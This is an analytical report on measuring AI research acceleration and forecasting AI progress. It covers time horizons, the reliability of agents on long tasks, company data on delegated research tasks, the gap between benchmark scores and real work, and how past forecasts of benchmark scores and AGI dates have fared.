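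Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research could therefore give an earlier warning than capability scores. AI developers have most of the data needed for these measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

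Whether the feedback grows stronger depends on what AI cannot yet speed up. Most of the current gains come from AI that assists researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks.

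## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to real work?

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A horizon of 16 hours would mean that the model fails half of the test tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Few employers would accept that failure rate, so the practical value of a longer horizon depends on how long a task the model can do reliably.

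### Reliability and task length

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay. Half of all attempts survive the first *h* hours and half of those survive the next *h*, so a task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success. The longest task an agent can do at a success rate *s* is *h*·log₂(1/*s*).

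The table applies this formula to a 16-hour horizon. For comparison, the last column uses the kind of logistic curve that METR fits. It passes through a 50% success rate at 16 hours and an 80% success rate at 4 hours, which is the 80% horizon METR found for Mythos Preview.

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant risk of failure | Longest task, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
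| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 58 seconds |

Nobody has checked the bottom rows of the table. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 successes in a row on tasks of similar length, but METR's whole task set had only 228 tasks in January 2026.

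The formula's prediction of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is fairly close, but its prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 was much too high. Based on METR's first estimate of that model's 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, while METR estimated 27 minutes.

A likely reason is that an agent is more likely to fail on some tasks than on others of the same length. For example, it might be ten times as likely to fail in any given minute on half of the tasks as on the other half. The riskier half would lower the success rate even for short tasks, and the safer half would keep it up for long ones. The 80% horizon would then be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, instead of the third that Ord's formula gives. A wider spread of risks would lower this ratio further.

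The same arithmetic also means that a small gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) emphasizes. If a model cannot repair its mistakes, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step lets it finish tasks about ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

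Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge by giving models the plan and the facts, leaving them only a long series of simple steps to carry out. Larger models completed more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were perfect on a single step. But models became more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were still in their context, although reasoning models largely avoided this problem. An agent's risk of failure can therefore rise during a task, which Ord's formula does not allow for.

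### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can compare these calculations with the work their own researchers give to agents. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) does this for January to July. The company sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need, had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

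In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition and still often fail at tasks of a few hours, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate.

A second post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and published on 18 November, gives figures for agents working on their own. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI. The other two are rough estimates from a logistic curve drawn through each month's two success rates, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two groups.

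| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at tasks they had usually failed, but not much more reliable on short ones. However, the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending the curve well below two hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

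These tasks do not fit a constant risk of failure either. Agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter group, so Ord's formula predicts 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI found 35%. The kind of work probably matters more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports broader categories from the same data, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

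With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate can look like progress. If they give agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks that involve writing code for running models, the average success rate is 52%. If monitoring tasks instead make up 70% of the total, the average rises to 63% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of its reported rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But the company also reported in September that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks more often, which would make a real improvement look smaller.

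### The gap between tests and company data

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the company data to challenge forecasts based on METR's chart. It puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google's chart, published with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, covers a single period. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures of the agents' tools.

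Estimates based on benchmarks are far higher. When Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons, the results are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly 6 hours for Google, 41 times the Google figure. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress, so a forecast that ignored it would be about 20 months early if the gap stayed the same size. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

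The usual reply is that the two sets of hours are for different people. METR's task lengths are for skilled programmers who are new to the code, and a specialist who knows it may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such a specialist, a tenfold correction reduces the gap to about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. Measured in doublings, that removes about two-thirds of OpenAI's gap and slightly less of Google's. But ten is the top of the range, and a fivefold correction would remove less than half of either gap.

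This reply explains much of the difference, but it doesn't make the forecasts right. An AI company that wants to automate its research has to replace the work of people who know its code. A model that can do tasks that take an outsider a month may only be able to do tasks that take these people three days, so the forecast has to measure tasks by how long they take these people.

The gap also depends on the success rate. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio applies to the benchmark-based estimate of 9 hours at 80%, the 50% horizon is about 35 hours. The curve through OpenAI's October figures gives 2.2 hours at 50%, so the gap is about 16-fold, and a tenfold correction removes most of it. The conversion from ECI scores is too rough to rely much on the exact figure, but it suggests that the remaining disagreement is largely about reliability, and that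 benchmarks are better at predicting which tasks an agent can sometimes do than which it can do reliably.

Faulty tasks could explain part of the gap, since 80% horizons are especially sensitive to them. If one task in ten were impossible, the measured 80% horizon would be nearly three times too short on a curve as shallow as OpenAI's in October. Naam finds that allowing for such problems does not change his overall conclusions much. Outsiders would need to see the tasks to judge how many were unfair to the agents.

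Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Some employees doubt that Argon's test scores match what it can do, especially in programming, and describe uneven results when it builds websites and applications, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Other employees think Google has caught up with its rivals, so these comments are weaker evidence than the task data.

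### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

METR described several reasons for such a gap when it introduced the time horizon in 2025. Witkin quotes its list of five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

- A program scores every task automatically, which makes the tasks less open-ended and leaves less room for judgment.
- The model does not have to work or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
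- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the model changes them.

METR also scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such features. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying the trend to such work therefore means extrapolating to messier tasks as well as to later dates.

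None of the models in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure is weak evidence of what models can do now. Second Thoughts notes that METR found fairly consistent results across the levels of messiness it tested. This suggests the trend is not limited to the tidiest tasks, but it is not evidence about tasks messier than any in the set.

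Witkin also suspects that some models had seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original set, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used and found that the tasks or their solutions were public in 21 of those 35. A model that remembers a solution will do worse on an employer's private code than its score suggests. He adds that METR paid hourly wages to the people it timed, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed and success.

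*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, makes the more basic objection that human time is an arbitrary measure of difficulty for a machine. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while a simple program can count them at any length. METR put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, but Marcus and Davis suspect that one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both.

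They are right that a horizon applies only to a particular set of tasks, so a model with a four-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in four hours. But they go too far in claiming that the chart is useless for prediction. The success rate on OpenAI's real tasks also rose in 2026 and was lower on longer tasks, as one would expect if the time a task takes a person is a rough guide to its difficulty. However, those tasks are mostly technical work at an AI company, so we can't tell from them whether the same is true of negotiation, teaching or management.

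### From code to finished software

Even when agents succeed at a real task, the gain may not reach the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A simple explanation is that writing code is only part of making a release. If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), releases rise by only 30%, because testing, design and decisions take as long as before. But the extra code might also be less useful, or developers might be starting more projects that they never release. The two percentages alone fit all of these explanations. The lack of extra downloads suggests another limit outside the developers' control, since people have only so much use for new software.

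OpenAI describes a similar dependence in its own research. New ideas, tests, infrastructure and training runs all have to work before a model improves, and failure at one stage can hold up the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text its agents produced.

As in the weak-link models of production, this could matter a lot at the October success rates. If a project needed an agent to launch a training run, monitor it and write code for running the finished model, with no help and independent chances of failure, it would succeed about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25). Raising the weakest of the three rates from 25% to 95% would bring this to only 26%. If the other two were already at 95%, the same improvement, with the same gain on a benchmark for that one skill, would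 raise the project's success rate from 23% to 86%.

In practice, people help agents with the steps they do poorly, so agents can be useful long before they can finish a project alone. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. The poll was small and the choice hypothetical, but the result is consistent with the researchers' heavy use of agents that fail more than half the time on tasks of a few hours.

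Such an agent saves time as long as its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent gets it right 46% of the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. If the researcher redoes every failed task, the average time is 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking took more than 83 minutes, using the agent would take longer on average than doing the task without it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers say that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so checking may often be slow.

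A gain in benchmark scores is good evidence that agents will help with more tasks that are well specified, but much weaker evidence that companies will produce more. To predict company output, a forecaster also needs to know how often people have to step in, how long it takes to check the agents' work, and which parts of the work agents have not improved at.

These quantities can also make usefulness rise suddenly. In the three-hour example, an agent with a 99% success rate would cut the average time per task to 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on checking. If the researcher then decided that the agent was reliable enough to leave unchecked, and discovering failures took no extra time, the average would fall to under two minutes. The researcher could then handle about 18 times as many tasks with the same agent. That decision might follow an improvement from 98% to 99%, a difference too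 small to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of 400 questions.

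## How have forecasts from partial measures fared, and can they allow for jumps?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field therefore has no resolved forecasts for judging whose dates to trust. But forecasts of benchmark scores resolve every year, and most published ones have been too low.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that they expected the record on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the record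 was about 68%. They had thought scores this high were very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast in video recognition, but slower in recognizing images altered to fool the model.

The forecast for MATH missed because of a jump by one model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Its developers released the result on the day the forecast fell due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the distributions could be, but that was not the main problem. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety to predict the MATH record for 2026 with no such limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

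Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores predictions that he and users of the forecasting site Metaculus made in July 2022, after Minerva's release. The new MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU record at the 66th, and the Metaculus forecasts were similar. He had also listed the improvements he expected to raise MATH scores. Most of them happened, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

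In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included forecasts of AI scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later achieved, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. If the three outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply roughly a one-in-740 chance of all three happening. But better language models raised all three scores, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones.

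The institute's newer panel also made a forecast that was too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The miss looks smaller in light of a reader's comment on that post, which points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The forecast was also about the best score by any model, so a lucky result from any one of several models could raise the record.

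In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

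The panel's longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030, which is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours. The experts' medians imply one doubling about every seven months during 2026, then one every two and a half to three years. These medians come from separate questions and may not reflect any one expert's view, but a panel that expected the trend to continue would not have given these answers. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

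Forecasts are not always too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

Extending a trend line can also work fairly well if the measure is broad. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and test it on past data. They fitted a line to the scores of leading models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was only slightly low, even though they deliberately chose the worst starting date, just before the first reasoning models.

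This test was done in hindsight, since nobody had the index in 2024. The error would also have grown if a forecaster had kept using the earlier trend. On the paper's scale, leading models gained 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 a year afterward, so a forecast at the old rate falls about a third of a unit further behind each year. After three years, the gap is about as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

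### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop through the end of 2027, as AI systems take over AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to check, even if any particular version is unlikely. The story's overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing.

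In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI 2027 group checked its own predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held throughout, the scenario's 33 months would take 51, and its final events would move from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The ratio might not hold, because later progress in the scenario speeds up once AI does the research, and the delay in reaching that stage could be longer or shorter than this scaling suggests.

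One of the measures was uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who use it. After the scenario came out, a METR trial found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed they had been 20% faster. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project concedes that its estimate of uplift for early 2025 was too high, and says that uplift in late 2025 was at about that estimated level. The grade therefore reflects both slower progress and a mistaken starting point, so the group thinks it is arguably too harsh.

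The grade covers only 2025, and a forecast made soon afterwards erred in the other direction. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March the writer's own mid-January prediction for the 50% time horizon was clearly too low.

### Why AGI dates can move later while scores rise

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. But they also write that in 2025 such forecasts put AGI about five years away, or near 2030, so the median seems to have moved a few years later while benchmark scores were rising. The size of this shift is uncertain because both figures are round. In late 2025, Kokotajlo also moved his forecast later, from about 2027 to about 2030.

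Such a shift can be reasonable because a forecast should respond to the difference between what happened and what the forecaster expected. Suppose someone thinks AGI is ten doublings of the time horizon away and expects a doubling every four months, which puts AGI at month 40. After a year the horizon has doubled twice instead of three times. Eight doublings remain, and at the observed pace of six months each they will take another 48 months. The forecast has moved from month 40 to month 60, even though the horizon has quadrupled.

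Forecast dates for AGI also drift later as years pass without it. A forecaster who gives AGI a constant 13% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already, always has a median about five years ahead, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes.

Another reason is that benchmarks may be a poor guide to AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone who thinks so can expect both fast gains on benchmarks and a late date for AGI without contradiction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be an example. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system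 existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The panel's low benchmark forecasts are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but only to the extent that the experts based the dates on benchmarks.

A group's median forecast can also change because different people are forecasting, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a further slight shortening in August 2026, after their group extended a model based on METR's horizons to include other measures.

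### What each method assumes about continuity

Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of forecasting AGI. The methods treat jumps and plateaus very differently.

| Method | Assumption about continuity | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | The recent rate continues | AI handles week-long projects between late 2026 and the late 2020s |
| Expert survey | None stated; each respondent has their own | Machines better than people at every task by 2047 (median, 2023) |
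| Compute-based model | Compute grows smoothly until it reaches a fixed requirement | Median of about 2050 in the 2020 version; about 2030 with newer data |
| Scenario | None; the writers can include a break | AI automates AI research by 2027 |

Trend extrapolation is the easiest forecasting method to check, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Someone also has to choose the point that counts as AGI.

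Compute-based models set a threshold for AGI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, or some similar quantity. The inputs change smoothly, but the result can still be abrupt because the models do not describe what AI can do just below the threshold. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions move the forecast date by decades. A later model by Tom Davidson includes AI speeding up AI research, so it allows growth to accelerate.

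Survey respondents can consider any possibility, including a jump, but readers cannot see how much weight each respondent gave it. The median forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. Experts also disagree widely about single milestones. In 2025, they were asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter said about 81% or more, and another quarter said about 30% or less. The next year, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

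Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from surveys, Metaculus and compute-based models all moving towards earlier dates. But they note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources.

Of these methods, only scenarios are designed to explore a break in the trend. A single scenario does not include the probability of that break, so forecasters have to estimate it separately.

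### Giving a jump or a stall its own odds

One way to do this is to divide the future into cases and give each a probability. Suppose again that AGI is ten doublings of some measure away. Suppose also, using invented odds, that there is a 60% chance that each doubling takes four months, a 25% chance that each takes seven, and a 15% chance that progress stalls before the tenth. AGI then arrives after 40 months in the first case, after 70 in the second and never in the third. The median is 40 months, because the chance that AGI has arrived passes 50% then. That chance never rises above 85%, so there is no 90th percentile and the average wait is infinite.

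A forecast could allow for a jump by adding a fourth case and moving ten percentage points of probability to it from the fastest case. In this fourth case, the first six doublings would take four months each, and a new method would then produce the last four at once.

| Months from now | Chance of AGI without the jump | Chance of AGI with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 10% |
| 40 | 60% | 60% |
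| 70 | 85% | 85% |
| Any later date | 85% | 85% |

The median is 40 months in both columns, so a forecaster who published only the median would hide the possibility of a jump, which matters most to anyone preparing for an early arrival. The median can also exaggerate a small change in the forecast. In the version without the jump, moving 11 percentage points from the fastest case to the stall lowers the chance of arrival by month 40 to 49% and raises the median from 40 to 70 months.

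The dates within each case are too exact. If the fastest case could end between months 30 and 50, and the slower one could end no earlier than month 60, the median would be about 47 months instead of 40. The stall also needs a description, because a ten-year pause and a permanent limit have very different consequences.

The method makes the odds of a jump or a stall explicit, but the forecaster still has to estimate them. AI Impacts' historical cases give a rough starting point for jumps, and tests of different growth curves give rough guidance on stalls. The distance of ten doublings is also a guess, and all ten could pass without AGI if AGI requires an ability that the measure does not capture.

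Forecasters can decide in advance how new results would change the odds. Suppose the chance that the measure stays flat for a year is 90% if progress has stalled, 5% in the fast case and 10% in the slow case. A flat year would then raise the chance of a stall from 15% to 71%. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this in a small pilot, described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress if certain hypothetical results came in. The answers can show whether people disagree about what the results will be or about what they would mean.

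### Checks that do not have to wait for AGI

A forecaster should name the metric and its rules before the results are known. Soon after Steinhardt's second set of forecasts fell due, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, above the record of 69.6%. Commenters on *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether it counted. One found nothing in the Metaculus question to rule it out. Another replied that the test was designed to be taken without a calculator, though the Metaculus question might not have said so. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a similar problem with its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She decided that the prediction had failed, then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed. A fixed metric can still saturate before the forecast falls due, as MMLU did.

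Following several measures guards against the quirks of any one. This matters most for claims that progress has sped up, because false alarms are common. Ho and colleagues simulated capability scores and found that their method could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If the pace had really doubled in one case out of ten, and the method always detected it, an alarm would be right only 23% of the time. A second alarm from an independent measure with the same error rate would raise this to 43%. Real measures are less independent, since many draw on the same benchmarks and the same few companies. A stricter threshold can miss real accelerations. The method counts only a twofold change as an acceleration, so it just missed the real one of 2024, which it measured at 1.95 times.

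Forecasters can also test a formula on models that weren't used to fit it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate their capability score to the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, too few for a reliable result. The researchers chose the held-out models at random, so many of them probably came from the same years as the others. The test therefore checks whether the formula can fill gaps in the data, but a forecaster needs it to work on later models. Holding out the newest models is a harder test, but it still can't include kinds of models that nobody has built yet.

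Forecasters also need a list of the abilities AI still lacks because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Suppose five abilities are missing and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2032. The chance of having all five by then is 33% if they depend on separate discoveries, but 80% if one improvement in how models learn would supply them all.

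Such a list also goes out of date quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that later models have tended to overcome such limits within months, though this trend could stop. An entry that stays on the list through several generations of models is more informative than a new one, but it still does not give a date, and the obstacle that ends up delaying AGI may not be on the list.
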